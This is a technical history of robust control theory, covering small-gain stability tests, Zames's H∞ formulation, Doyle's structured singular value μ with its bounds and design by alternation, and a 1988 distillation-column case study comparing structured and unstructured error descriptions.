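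In 1978 a group at Honeywell that included Doyle, Safonov and Gunter Stein began measuring model error by its maximum singular value. They could then represent the error as a stable block Δ and assume only that its maximum singular value stayed below some bound at each frequency. The set of all such Δ covers both neglected dynamics and wrong parameters, and the engineer needs to know very little about either.

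To test a design, the engineer redraws the system as two blocks in a loop. The block M contains the nominal plant and controller with their own feedback loop already closed. Signals pass from M into Δ and from Δ back into M. At any frequency ω, each block is a matrix of complex numbers that record how much it amplifies and delays each signal. If M and Δ are both stable, the combined loop is stable whenever

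σmax(M(jω)) × σmax(Δ(jω)) < 1 at every frequency ω,

where σmax is the maximum singular value and j is the square root of −1. Engineers know this as the small-gain condition. The product limits how much a signal can grow in one trip round the loop, so if it is below 1, every signal shrinks.

George Zames and Irwin Sandberg had developed this kind of argument in the 1960s for nonlinear systems. They used it as a sufficient condition for stability, so a loop that violated it might still be stable. The condition is also necessary if Δ may be any matrix within the norm bound.

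To see why, suppose that σmax(M) is 4 at some frequency, and that the uncertainty set contains every error of size up to 1/4. There is then a signal v of length 1 that M turns into 4u, where u also has length 1. Choose

Δ = (1/4)vu*,

where u* is the conjugate transpose of u. This matrix turns u into v/4 and sends every signal perpendicular to u to zero. Its maximum singular value is exactly 1/4, so it belongs to the set. A signal u that enters Δ leaves as v/4, and M turns v/4 back into u. The signal comes back unchanged after every trip and the oscillation never dies away, so the loop isn't stable. (A stable system with suitable gains and phase shifts can always reproduce this Δ at the one frequency that matters.)

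So the test is exact for the full ball. Whenever it rejects a loop, some error in the ball destabilises that loop. In his 1996 paper, Doyle says that robust control added this necessity of the condition to the older small-gain methods, and that the emphasis on it prompted much of the later work on conservatism. Once engineers knew exactly which set of errors the test was right for, they could ask how closely that set resembled the errors of a real plant.

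### Zames's formulation

Norm bounds had so far been used mostly to study stability. *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (Zames, 1981) extended them to performance and made controller design a worst-case problem. LQG assumes a disturbance with known statistics. Zames assumed only that the disturbance belonged to a given set, such as narrow-band signals anywhere in the audible range, and looked for the feedback that minimised the largest weighted response. He also described an uncertain plant as a member of a ball around a nominal plant, and asked how far feedback could shrink that ball. For both purposes he used the H∞ norm, which is a system's peak gain. This norm is convenient for feedback systems because the peak gain of two systems in series is at most the product of their separate peak gains, whereas the quadratic measure used in LQG has no such simple bound. Zames also proved that greater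 uncertainty about the plant reduces the ability of feedback to suppress disturbances.

Engineers used the same norm for disturbances and model errors partly for convenience. The variance measure in LQG suits ordinary noise, which spreads its energy over many frequencies. The H∞ norm assumes the worst case, in which all the noise energy is at the frequency where the loop responds most. Doyle admits that this would seem misguided if it didn't allow engineers to handle noise and model error together. "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything," he writes. The resulting design can therefore be too pessimistic about noise even if the ball of model errors is exactly right.

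### How covering makes the test conservative

The small-gain test is exact for one unrestricted error at one place in the loop. Real plants have errors in several places, such as the actuators and the sensors. To use the test, the engineer has to convert the actuator error into an equivalent error at the sensors, combine it with the sensor error, and cover all the possible results with a single ball.

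A simple invented plant shows how much this can add. Let its outputs be

y₁ = u₁ + 100u₂ and y₂ = u₂.

The controller inverts these equations and adjusts the commands until each measured output reaches its target. Each of the two actuators and two sensors has its own constant gain error of up to 10%. To raise y₂ by one unit without moving y₁, the controller sets u₂ = 1 and u₁ = −100, so that their effects on y₁ cancel. If the first actuator is 10% too strong and the second is 10% too weak, the effects on y₁ are −110 and +90. y₁ then changes by −20, so the error measured at the outputs is 2,000% of the requested one-unit change.

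If P is the plant matrix and Δ contains the actuator errors δ₁ and δ₂ on its diagonal, the equivalent error at the outputs is PΔP⁻¹. This matrix has δ₁ and δ₂ on the diagonal, 100(δ₂ − δ₁) in the top right corner, and zero in the bottom left. With the sensor errors included, the top right entry can reach 22 in absolute value, so a ball centred on zero must have a radius of at least 22 to cover all the combinations of errors. For this controller, the peak gain of M is 1, so the small-gain test is satisfied only for balls with a radius below 1, and the loop fails it by a wide margin.

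But the loop is stable for every combination of these 10% errors. The second output depends only on its own actuator and sensor. Its errors disturb the first output, but the first output does not affect the second, so the disturbance cannot build up. The instability comes from other members of the ball. One of them, with a size of only 2, makes every correction push the wrong way by reversing the sign of both measurements, which no combination of 10% gain errors could do.

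If we replace the 100 in the plant with a larger number, the required radius grows in proportion while the real loop stays stable. The excess can therefore be arbitrarily large, as Doyle, Wall and Stein wrote of the general case in 1982. Moving the sensor errors to the actuators doesn't help here, because the same factor of 100 appears. The engineer could also leave the errors where they are, collect them in one large matrix and let every entry vary, but that would allow errors in which a command to one actuator corrupts the reading of an unrelated sensor.

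The test is only partly misleading about this plant. When the second target changes by one unit, the mismatched actuators can push the first output about seven units away from its target before it recovers. A designer might well reject the controller for that reason, but the test was meant for checking stability.

A false rejection by a conservative test can also lead to a pessimistic design, because designers usually weaken the controller to pass the test. In this example, the designer would have to reduce the peak gain of M below 1/22, and the outputs would then follow less than 5% of any change in their targets. In the extreme case Lehtomaki describes, the most robust control system for a plant that is stable by itself has no feedback at all.

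Lehtomaki considered tests based only on the size of the error conservative in many cases, and he devoted a large part of his thesis to improving them. His alternative tests also use information about the form of the error, so they can guarantee stability for larger errors. He warned, however, that what engineers know about a plant is "not always easily interpreted" in the mathematical form these tests require.

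The idea of using structure is older than the singular-value tests. In 1975 Wong studied a separate uncertain gain in each channel, with no interaction between the errors. By 1980 several researchers were rescaling the channels to make the norm test less conservative for such errors, and Safonov had introduced the symbol km for the exact margin. In 1982 Doyle named the reciprocal of this margin the structured singular value, μ.

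## 1982–1985: the structured singular value

The small-gain test treats all the errors in a loop as one unrestricted matrix. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), a group at Honeywell, published a test that keeps each error in its own place. Their paper, *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced the structured singular value, μ, as a "nonconservative measure of performance" for feedback systems whose errors have a known structure. Computing μ requires a matrix for the known part of the loop and a list of the errors that can occur.

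### Taking the errors out of the loop

The heater valve described earlier delivers 1 + 0.2x units for each unit commanded, with x between −1 and 1. We can redraw it as a perfect valve with a side branch. The branch multiplies the command by 0.2 and then by x, and adds the result to the valve's output. If we cut the branch on both sides of x, the error x becomes a separate box with one input and one output, and everything left in the diagram is known.

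The engineer does this for every uncertain component. Let zᵢ be the signal that enters error i and wᵢ the signal that leaves it. Stacking these signals into vectors gives

w = Δz and z = Mw.

Δ is a diagonal matrix of the errors, because each error acts only on its own signal. M contains the nominal plant, the controller and the connections between them. It also contains the factors that set the tolerances, such as the 0.2, so every error in Δ has a maximum size of 1.

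For a loop with two imprecise actuators and two imprecise sensors, Δ is a 4-by-4 matrix with four errors on its diagonal. The other 12 entries are zero, but the small-gain test does not account for this.

The entries on the diagonal can also be blocks. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, use two kinds. A full block is a matrix with no internal restrictions, suited to neglected dynamics in a component with several inputs and outputs. A repeated scalar block contains the same number several times, for an uncertain quantity that enters the equations at several points. A mass on a spring with a damper needs only three single errors, one each for the mass, the damping and the stiffness. An engineer may know only an error's size and the component it belongs to. In a system of several components, even that is structural information, because an error in one component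 cannot act directly on the signals of another.

### Definition and stability theorem

At any one frequency, M and Δ are matrices of complex numbers. A signal that goes once round the loop must satisfy z = MΔz, or (I − MΔ)z = 0, where I is the identity matrix. If I − MΔ has an inverse, the only solution is z = 0. If it is singular, meaning that it has no inverse, some non-zero signal reproduces itself on every trip and the oscillation never dies away. A matrix is singular exactly when its determinant is zero, so the definition is

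μ(M) = 1 / min { σmax(Δ) : Δ has the allowed structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0 }.

If no allowed Δ makes the determinant zero, μ is 0. The maximum singular value of a block-diagonal Δ is the largest of its blocks' maximum singular values. A limit of 1 on σmax(Δ) therefore lets every error reach its full tolerance at the same time, as the square does in the example of two actuators with independent errors.

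Packard and Doyle admit that using the reciprocal is partly a matter of taste, but it keeps μ finite when no error is dangerous, and it makes two familiar quantities special cases. If Δ may be any matrix, μ(M) equals σmax(M), and the test is the small-gain test again. If Δ must be a single number times the identity, so that every channel has the same error, μ(M) equals the spectral radius of M, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For any other structure, μ(M) lies between these two values, inclusive.

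Suppose M is stable. The stability theorem then states that the loop is stable for every stable Δ with the allowed structure and a size of at most 1 if and only if

μ(M(jω)) < 1 at every frequency ω.

One half of the theorem follows from letting an error grow gradually from zero. The loop starts out stable, and before it can become unstable, it must reach a point where an oscillation at some frequency neither grows nor dies away. At that point, det(I − MΔ) is zero at that frequency. If μ is below 1 at every frequency, no allowed error of size 1 or less can bring the loop to that point. For the other half, suppose μ is at least 1 at some frequency. By definition, some allowed Δ of size 1 or less makes the determinant zero at that frequency, and a stable system can match that Δ there, as in the small-gain argument.

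So when the test rejects a loop, the set of errors the engineer described contains at least one that destabilises it. The peak of μ over all frequencies also determines how large the errors can get before one could destabilise the loop. If the peak is 0.5, the loop stays stable for all errors less than twice as large as the tolerances.

This reverses the verdict on the plant in which the first output depended on u₁ + 100u₂. The small-gain test rejected that loop by a wide margin. If the four 10% errors in its actuators and sensors are kept separate, and the controller moves each output towards its target at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, the determinant splits into two factors, one for each output, and the 100 appears in neither. The peak of μ is then about 0.14, so the loop tolerates errors of up to about 71%, seven times the actual 10%.

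That limit of 71% allows for errors that shift the phase of a signal. In the worst case, an actuator and its sensor each weaken the signal to 71% of its strength and delay it by an eighth of a cycle. Constant gain errors cause no delay, and the loop would remain stable with constant errors of up to 100%, the point at which a device stops responding. Doyle's 1982 version of μ allows every error to be complex, so it is still somewhat conservative for errors that are real numbers. Much of the later research addressed this problem.

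### Two errors that are dangerous only together

A 2-by-2 matrix is enough to show what structure changes. At some frequency, let

M = [0, 10; 0.1, 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. M multiplies the signal from the second error by 10 and sends it to the first. It multiplies the signal from the first error by 0.1 and sends it to the second.

The maximum singular value of M is 10, so the small-gain test guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 0.1. That limit is correct for an unrestricted Δ. For example, Δ could have a single non-zero entry, 0.1 in the bottom left corner. This error feeds a tenth of the signal arriving at the first error's position into the second channel. M multiplies that by 10 and returns it to the first position at its original strength.

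If Δ is diagonal, this shortcut does not exist. With errors δ₁ and δ₂,

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − (10 × 0.1)δ₁δ₂ = 1 − δ₁δ₂.

A signal passes through both errors on its way around the loop, and is multiplied once by 10 and once by 0.1, so the two factors cancel. The determinant is zero only if δ₁δ₂ = 1, so at least one error must have a size of 1 or more. The smallest destabilising pair is δ₁ = δ₂ = 1. Therefore μ = 1, and the true margin is ten times the margin given by the small-gain test.

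An engineer could also test the errors one at a time. If either δ₁ or δ₂ is zero, the determinant is 1 whatever the value of the other. Each test therefore gives an unlimited margin, even though two errors of size 1 together destabilise the loop. μ thus corrects tests that are too optimistic as well as those that are too pessimistic.

The optimistic mistake was common. According to Safonov and Fan, engineers in the 1970s still designed systems with several feedback loops one loop at a time, even though Rosenbrock and McMorran had asked in 1971 for an adequate margin when the loop gains changed "in all combinations". Safonov and Fan credit Doyle with a simple example in 1979 that showed the danger of designing one loop at a time.

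Testing one error at a time can also mislead when each separate test finds a definite limit. Let M = [1, 100; 1, 1]. The determinant is now

(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) − 100δ₁δ₂.

With one error at zero, the other must reach 1 to make this vanish. With δ₁ = δ₂ = 1/11, both terms equal 100/121 and the determinant is zero. No smaller pair has this effect, so μ is 11. The three ways of testing give very different limits on the size of the errors:

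| Matrix M | Small-gain test | One error at a time | Both errors, with structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 10; 0.1, 0] | 0.1 | No limit | 1 |
| [1, 100; 1, 1] | 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 |

For the second matrix, the small-gain test understates the true margin by a factor of 9, and testing one error at a time overstates it by a factor of 11. Averaging the two results or choosing between them would not be reliable, because the true margin depends on how strongly a signal that passes through one error returns through the other, and neither test measures that.

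The first matrix also shows that μ is not a norm, despite its name. The norm of a sum can never exceed the sum of the norms, but μ violates this when M is split into [0, 10; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0.1, 0]. In each part, signals can travel between the two errors in only one direction, so no diagonal Δ can close a loop and μ is 0. The μ of their sum is 1.

### Bounds from below and above

The definition of μ is hard to use directly because a search for the smallest destabilizing Δ can stop at a local minimum. In *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, Doyle (1985) instead gives upper and lower bounds on μ that are easier to compute.

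For the lower bound, let U be a matrix with the same structure as Δ that changes the direction or phase of signals but not their strength. Suppose MU has a nonzero eigenvalue λ. Then Δ = U/λ has the allowed structure and a size of 1/|λ|, and it makes I − MΔ singular. So μ is at least |λ|, and the spectral radius of MU is a lower bound on μ for every such U. Doyle proved in 1982 that the best choice of U always gives μ exactly. In practice, the spectral radius has many local maxima below the global one, so a numerical search may stop at one of them and report a value below μ.

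For the upper bound, let D be a diagonal matrix with one positive number for each full block of Δ. (A repeated scalar block allows a more general D.) Multiplying the signals by D amounts to measuring each channel in different units. The change replaces M with DMD⁻¹ and leaves Δ as it was, because each error has the same units at its input and output. A change of units cannot affect whether the loop is stable, so μ is the same for both matrices. But it can change the maximum singular value a great deal, and every D gives an upper bound:

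spectral radius of MU ≤ μ(M) ≤ σmax(DMD⁻¹).

For M = [0, 10; 0.1, 0], let D have 1 and 10 on its diagonal. Scaling changes the top right entry to 1 × 10/10 = 1 and the bottom left entry to 10 × 0.1/1 = 1. The scaled matrix is [0, 1; 1, 0], and its maximum singular value is 1. The eigenvalues of M are 1 and −1, so the lower bound is also 1 without any search over U. The excess in the small-gain test came entirely from a poor choice of units. The same D turns [1, 100; 1, 1] into [1, 10; 10, 1], whose maximum singular value is 11.

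Safonov and Doyle showed that the search for the best D is convex, so it has no false minima and a computer can solve it reliably. If the upper bound is below 1 at every frequency, the loop is stable for every allowed error. If the lower bound is at least 1 somewhere, the calculation has produced a specific error that destabilises the loop. When 1 lies between the bounds, the engineer can't tell from them whether the loop is stable for every allowed error. Doyle recommended computing both bounds, partly because an unusually wide gap is a sign that the search for U has stopped at a false peak and should restart from another point.

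D may differ from one frequency to the next if the errors do not change over time. Packard and Doyle show that using a single D for all frequencies extends the guarantee to errors that vary while the system is running. The single-D test is harder to pass, so an engineer who uses it for constant errors may reject a sound design. The frequency-by-frequency test gives no guarantee when the errors change over time.

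### How close the upper bound comes

Doyle proved in 1982 that the best D gives μ exactly when there are up to three full blocks. The reason lies in how each block returns its part of a signal. Suppose the best D has already been applied, and consider a signal that the scaled matrix stretches by the full σmax. An error of size 1/σmax can use this signal to destabilise the loop only if each block restores its own part to its original strength, since no block can make up for a loss in another. The signal is therefore suitable only if the matrix multiplies the strength in every block by σmax.

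At the best D, several signals are usually stretched equally, and we can look among them for a suitable one. Each candidate has a list of differences in squared strength, one for each block. The differences add to zero, so with three blocks only two are independent and we can plot each candidate as a point in a plane. Because D is optimal, zero must be a weighted average of these points. With three blocks the points form a convex set, which contains all its own averages, so zero is one of the points and a suitable signal exists. With four blocks the points lie in three dimensions and may form the surface of a sphere around zero, in which case zero is an average of the points but not one of them.

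Packard and Doyle give a 4-by-4 matrix of this kind. Its upper bound is 1, but μ is about 0.873, according to an extensive search for the worst error. The bound is therefore about 15% too high, and a loop with this matrix would tolerate errors of size up to 1.15, though the bound guarantees only 1.

That was about the largest gap anyone had seen with non-repeated complex blocks. Doyle reported that extensive numerical experiments had not found one above about 15%, whatever the number of blocks or the size of the matrix, and that for most matrices the two bounds nearly agreed. He warned that worse cases might exist but be hard to find. Engineers at Honeywell, Joe Wall in particular, had been computing approximate bounds routinely before anyone had proved much about them. The bounds usually agreed within a few percent, which suggested there was a theorem to look for.

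Doyle's warning was justified. Treil proved in *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value µ and Its Upper Bound* that the ratio of the upper bound to μ can grow without limit as the number of blocks increases. Some researchers had conjectured that the ratio never exceeded a fixed constant, perhaps 2. The proof doesn't show how many blocks are needed for a large gap. Megretski had earlier shown that the ratio grows no faster than a constant times the number of blocks. Treil suspects that the true rate is closer to the logarithm of that number, which would explain why the experiments never found a bad case.

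Repeated blocks can cause a larger gap even in small problems. Packard and Doyle construct 4-by-4 matrices with one repeated block and two single errors for which μ is 1 and the upper bound comes arbitrarily close to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. In such a case the test could reject a loop that tolerates errors more than twice as large as the test allows. The 15% figure therefore summarizes experience with one kind of error and is not a guarantee. But the mistake is always on the safe side, and it is usually far smaller than the mistake from ignoring structure, which has no limit even for two errors.

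### Earlier versions of the margin

μ is the reciprocal of Safonov's km, which predates 1982. In his 1977 doctoral thesis, Safonov pulled the uncertain gains out of the system and placed them in a diagonal feedback block. He called km the "excess stability margin" in a 1980 report for Honeywell and published the work in 1981.

This chronology comes from Safonov and Fan, and Safonov had an obvious interest in it. They remark that Doyle's first paper on μ contained "a pithy summary of known results, but relatively few citations". Treil, who was not involved, also says that the margin came before μ. Doyle and colleagues thanked Safonov by name for contributing to their 1982 paper. Safonov and Fan do credit Doyle with proving that the scaled bound is exact for up to three errors, and Doyle, Wall and Stein with extending the method from stability to performance.

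The mathematician Raymond Redheffer had already proved in 1959, using a quite different argument, that the upper bound is exact for two full blocks. According to Packard and Doyle, few control engineers knew of this work until the theory of μ was well developed.

### Performance as a fictitious error

Stability is a minimum requirement. In the plant with the factor of 100, mismatched actuators could push the first output far off target even though the loop stayed stable. Engineers also want robust performance, meaning that the loop meets its specification for every plant in the uncertainty set.

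Let d be the outside disturbances and commands, and let e be the signals that should stay small, such as tracking errors. After suitable weighting, the specification is that the peak gain from d to e must be below 1. This can be restated as a stability condition by adding a fictitious block, Δp, that feeds e back into d. If Δp can be any stable system of size 1 or less, the small-gain test is exact, so the loop through Δp is stable for every such block exactly when the specification is met.

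The real errors Δ and the fictitious error Δp can then be separate blocks on the diagonal of one matrix. The robust performance theorem, which Doyle calls "the real payoff for using μ", states that the loop is stable and meets its specification for every allowed Δ of size at most 1 if and only if μ for this larger structure is below 1 at every frequency.

Before this, an engineer could check performance without errors and stability with errors. A loop can pass both checks and still perform badly when errors occur. Suppose the plant with the factor of 100 must keep tracking errors within twice the change in the targets at every frequency. The nominal loop meets this specification with a peak gain of 1, and the stability test gave a μ of only 0.14. But if one actuator is 10% too strong and the other 10% too weak, an oscillation of the second target at the worst frequency moves the first output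 ten times as far. The loop misses the specification by a factor of five, so the μ for robust performance must be above 1.

The combined test can also be exact. If the actuators are the only source of error, the structure has three blocks (the two actuator errors and the fictitious block), and the bound from the best D equals μ.

A peak μ above 1 still guarantees a weaker level of performance over a smaller set of errors. If the peak is 1.25, the loop keeps the gain from d to e below 1.25 for all errors smaller than 1/1.25 = 0.8. Packard and Doyle note that the two limits are always reciprocals. To test any other combination, such as the full set of errors with a looser specification, the engineer has to rescale part of M and compute μ again.

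This theorem depends on measuring performance with the H∞ norm, because that norm makes a performance specification equivalent to a stability condition. A design that meets a μ specification can therefore still be conservative, because it guards against worst-case disturbances and against combinations of extreme errors that rarely occur.

### Designing a controller by alternation

Analysis takes the controller K as given. In design, the engineer looks for the K that makes the peak of μ as small as possible. No direct method was available, so Doyle proposed minimising the upper bound instead:

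min over K and D of the peak over frequency of σmax(DM(K)D⁻¹),

where M(K) is the known part of the loop with controller K in place. The method alternates between the two unknowns. With D fixed, finding the best K is an ordinary H∞ design problem, and a complete method for solving such problems had recently become available. With K fixed, finding the best D at each frequency is the convex search used in analysis. The engineer then fits a stable system to the values of D found at the separate frequencies, builds it into the plant model and designs K again. The cycle continues until the bound stops improving.

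If both searches succeed and the fitted D is accurate, no step makes the bound worse. But the alternation can stop at a poor design, because the problem is convex in K alone (after a standard change of variables) and in D alone, but not in the two together. A walker who may move only north–south or east–west can get stuck in a diagonal valley in the same way, because every permitted step leads uphill even though the valley floor slopes down.

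Doyle illustrates this with a problem that has only one design parameter, q. It is equivalent to choosing q to minimise μ for the matrix [1, 1; q, −1] with two separate errors. The best choice is q = 0, which gives μ = 1. With a scale d, the upper bound is the maximum singular value of

[1, d; q/d, −1].

For a fixed d, the bound is smallest when q = d². For a fixed positive q, it is smallest when d = √q. If the engineer starts with q = 1 and d = 1, each is already the best choice for the other, so the method stops at once. The bound there is √2, about 1.41, although other choices of q and d bring it as close to 1 as we like. Every other point on the curve q = d² is a stopping point too. Because there are only two blocks, the upper bound equals μ throughout, so the whole loss of 41% comes from the search.

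In this small case the engineer can avoid this problem by working out the best q for each d before choosing d. The bound then becomes √(1 + d²), which falls steadily towards 1 as d approaches 0. Doyle showed that the same approach works when M is a fixed matrix and K may be any matrix. He did not know whether it could be extended to real controllers, which can respond to measurements only after they arrive. He suggested using the approach to choose the first D.

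Eight years later the problem was still open. Packard and Doyle describe the theoretical basis for design as much weaker than that for analysis. In one of their examples, with two adjustable scales, a good design exists only if one scale is below about 0.005 and the other is above about 2. Either scale can be the small one, so the good values form two thin, separate regions. Nothing directs a search that starts near one region toward the other. Still, they report that engineers had used the method successfully in many applications. An engineer can also check any finished controller with the analysis bounds, so a poor search leads to worse performance but not to a false guarantee.

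## 1988: a distillation column analysed with and without structure

An author can make the effect of structure as large as they like in a two-by-two example. In *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988) measured it on a model of an industrial distillation column, using two choices of input flows and two descriptions of the actuator errors. Whether a controller passed or failed depended on the description for one choice of flows but not for the other.

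### The column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling and condensing it many times. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down, and the component that boils more easily (the light one) collects at the top. The column in the study has 40 ideal trays and splits an even mixture of two components into a top product that is 99% light component and a bottom product that is 1% light.

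The controller must hold both compositions at their targets. In the arrangement most common in industry, it adjusts the reflux, which is condensed liquid returning to the top of the column, and the boilup, which is vapour rising from a heater at the bottom. Small changes in these flows eventually change the two compositions by

G × (change in reflux, change in boilup), where G = [0.878, −0.864; 1.082, −1.096].

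The model approaches these final values with a time constant of 75 minutes.

Increasing reflux alone by one unit raises the two compositions by 0.878 and 1.082, but increasing both flows by one unit each raises the top composition by only 0.014 and lowers the bottom one by 0.014. G stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1.972 and at least 0.0139. The ratio, 141.7, is the condition number, and engineers call a plant with a large condition number ill-conditioned.

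The difference arises because the flow of top product, the distillate, has to match the amount of light component in the feed almost exactly, and more reflux with less boilup reduces that flow. If 100 units of feed contain 50 units of light component and the column draws off 51 units at the top, at least one of those must be heavy component. The impurity in the top product then roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Raising reflux and boilup together leaves both product flows unchanged and circulates more material inside the column, which makes both products only slightly purer.

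### Why inverting the plant fails

An inverse-based controller multiplies the desired change in the compositions by G⁻¹, which cancels the plant's uneven response. With a perfect model it works very well, and each composition follows its own target with a time constant of 1.43 minutes. Skogestad and colleagues then assumed that each actuator could change its flow by 20% too much or too little.

The 20% applies to the change in flow, not the whole flow, so it is less extreme than it sounds. *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance* (Skogestad and Morari, 1987) gives the example of a flow that should rise from 100 to 110 units but rises to 111. The change is 10% too large, although the flow itself is only about 1% too high.

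Suppose the target for the top composition rises by one unit and the target for the bottom composition is unchanged. The controller signals an increase of 39.94 units in reflux and 39.43 in boilup. Nearly all of this extra flow circulates within the column, and the product flows change only by the difference, 0.51. If the reflux actuator is 20% too strong and the boilup actuator 20% too weak, the flows rise by 47.9 and 31.5 instead. The difference is then 16.4, which is 32 times the intended change, and it acts in the direction to which the column is most sensitive. Without further correction, the top composition would change by about 15 units and the bottom one by about 17. Feedback corrects the error, but in the simulation both compositions reached about 6 before settling at 1 and 0.

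As in the earlier plant with the factor of 100, the actuator errors Δ act like an error GΔG⁻¹ at the outputs, so a desired change r becomes r + GΔG⁻¹r. For this pair of errors,

GΔG⁻¹ = [13.8, −11.1; 17.2, −13.8].

The damage comes from the mismatch between the actuators. If both were 20% too strong, GΔG⁻¹ would be just 0.2 times the identity.

The specification for the μ analysis required a response with a time constant of about 20 minutes and allowed no disturbance to be amplified more than twofold. The allowed error was 20% for slow changes and rose to 100% for fast ones, to cover delays of about a minute. The inverse-based controller easily met the specification without errors (μ = 0.50) and remained stable for every allowed error (μ = 0.53). But its μ for robust performance, which requires meeting the specification for every allowed error, was 5.78, far above the limit of 1. Separate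 checks of performance and stability would have missed this failure.

### One controller, two verdicts

The column can also run with distillate and boilup as the controller's inputs. A separate level controller then returns whatever condensed liquid the distillate flow doesn't take, so the reflux adjusts itself. The gain matrix becomes

G = [−0.878, 0.014; −1.082, −0.014].

Its condition number is 70.8, so the plant is still ill-conditioned. An inverse-based controller with the same tuning gives the same response on the perfect model. To raise the top composition by one unit, it cuts the distillate by 0.51 and raises the boilup by 39.43. The distillate command alone now sets the product flows, and a 20% error in the large boilup command affects only the circulation. With the same pair of errors, the compositions change by 0.98 and 0.22, close to the intended 1 and 0.

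Skogestad and colleagues found a μ for robust performance of 0.95 (0.97 in a table in the same paper) when the two actuator errors were independent, so that Δ was diagonal. The controller therefore meets its specification for every allowed pair of errors. When they let Δ be any 2-by-2 matrix of the same size, μ was about 4.1, and the same controller missed the specification by a wide margin.

The larger set includes errors in which a boilup command also changes the distillate flow. If the entry for this cross-effect is 0.2, the extra 39.43 units of boilup add 7.9 units of distillate, when the controller wanted to remove 0.51. With that single entry in Δ,

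GΔG⁻¹ = [−6.9, 5.6; −8.5, 6.9].

Skogestad and colleagues accept that such cross-effects might occur in some plants, for instance where two actuators are very close together. They think it more reasonable to assume that the distillation column's actuators are independent.

With reflux and boilup, μ is the same under both descriptions. The table sets these results beside the largest factor by which GΔG⁻¹ can stretch a vector when the errors are at most 20%, which follows from the gain matrices:

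| Inputs | Allowed errors | Largest stretch by GΔG⁻¹ | μ for robust performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux and boilup | Independent | 28 | 5.78 |
| Reflux and boilup | Any 2-by-2 matrix | 28 | 5.78 |
| Distillate and boilup | Independent | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Distillate and boilup | Any 2-by-2 matrix | 14 | 4.1 |

For an unrestricted Δ, the largest stretch is the size of the error times the condition number, which is 0.2 × 141.7 = 28 with reflux and boilup and 0.2 × 70.8 = 14 with distillate and boilup. With reflux and boilup, independent errors in the two flows are enough to reach this maximum. The controller's largest commands raise both flows by nearly the same amount, and opposite errors turn part of this into a rise in one flow and a fall in the other, the change to which the column is most sensitive. With distillate and boilup, only a cross-effect can turn a large change in circulation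 into a change in the product flows, and a diagonal Δ has no cross-effects.

So a more accurate description of the error structure can't remove the poor result for reflux and boilup. Reducing the inverse-based controller's gain to a fifth brought μ down only to 3.29. Two single-loop controllers, one for each composition, gave 1.70. They hardly react to actuator errors, but they are slow to correct a change that needs more circulation. A controller designed by the alternating method of the previous section gave 1.06. With distillate and boilup, just reducing the inverse-based controller's gain gave 0.63. An engineer who relied on the unrestricted description could have needlessly rejected the better arrangement or weakened its controller.

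For the inverse-based controller, the structured and unstructured descriptions give different results only for performance. With two single-loop controllers on distillate and boilup, the results differ for stability as well. The structured test gave a μ of 0.37, while the test using the maximum singular value wrongly predicted instability for very small errors.

The condition number is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. Skogestad and Morari recommend the relative gain array, where each entry is the product of an entry of G and the matching entry of its transposed inverse. The top left entry of the array is 35.1 for reflux and boilup and 0.45 for distillate and boilup. These numbers are the coefficients of δ₁ in the top left entry of GΔG⁻¹, which is 35.1δ₁ − 34.1δ₂ in the first arrangement and 0.45δ₁ + 0.55δ₂ in the second. A large condition number does imply sensitivity to unrestricted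 input errors, but Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, add that this kind of error "often does not occur in practice".

### Where the error enters

Structure also includes where an error occurs. Skogestad and colleagues kept reflux and boilup as the control inputs, kept the original inverse-based controller, and moved the error from the plant's input to its output without changing its size. μ fell from 5.78 to 0.96, so a controller that fails badly with actuator errors appears to pass.

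An error at the output acts after the plant, so the desired change r becomes (I + Δ)GG⁻¹r = r + Δr, and a 20% error remains 20%. Skogestad and Havre (1996), in *The Use of RGA and Condition Number as Robustness Measures*, give the general result: output errors pose no particular problem for performance at the output if the loop has a reasonable stability margin, but the plant can greatly amplify input errors. They calculated that, with reflux and boilup as the inputs and 20% errors of opposite sign in the two, a target oscillating at the worst frequency produces a tracking error 14 times as large as the oscillation.

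A ball at the output would need a radius of 28, instead of 0.2, to cover the actuator errors. The figure of 0.96 comes from the ball of radius 0.2, which leaves out most of them.

A similar choice arises in predictive control, where the controller repeatedly optimises its future commands using a model that includes disturbances. In *Robustness of MPC and Disturbance Models for Multivariable Ill-conditioned Processes*, Pannocchia and Rawlings (2001) found that, for an ill-conditioned plant, placing the disturbances at the input makes the controller robust to modelling errors, while the most common practice of placing them at the output does not.

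### Too many separate errors

Skogestad and colleagues recommend lumping sources of error together wherever possible instead of listing each one separately. Lumping them makes the computation easier. Keeping many errors separate can also make the analysis very conservative, because their joint worst case becomes very unlikely and, if the errors are correlated, may be impossible.

The column's four gains vary a great deal with operating conditions, so an engineer might give each one its own independent error. Errors of only 0.7% could then make G singular. With G singular, no change in the flows could produce certain combinations of composition changes, so no controller could hold both targets.

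The real gains vary together. Skogestad and Morari (1988), in *LV-Control of a High-Purity Distillation Column*, examined the same column at an operating point where the top product is 90% light component and the bottom product 0.2%. The gain matrix there is

[1.604, −1.602; 0.01865, −0.02148].

The top two gains have almost doubled and the bottom two have fallen by about 98%, but the matrix is still invertible. If the errors in the gains were treated as independent, a set wide enough to include this matrix would also include many singular matrices that the column never produces.

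Skogestad and colleagues replaced the four errors with a single uncertain number that shifts all the gains together. For the original inverse-based controller on distillate and boilup, adding a 35% variation in this number to the actuator errors raised μ from 0.97 to 1.07. Adding 35% errors in the time constants instead raised it to 1.18. That controller had therefore passed narrowly only because the actuators were treated as the only source of error. The lower-gain version still passed with either addition, with μ at 0.73 and 0.81 respectively. Because the two additions had such similar effects, the engineer could keep just one of them.

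### What the simple model leaves out

Skogestad and colleagues call their model "admittedly a very crude model" of a strongly nonlinear plant. It is still enough to prove that an ill-conditioned plant need not be sensitive to independent actuator errors, and that the choice of error description can reverse the conclusion of an analysis. It does not show whether a particular controller would work on a real column.

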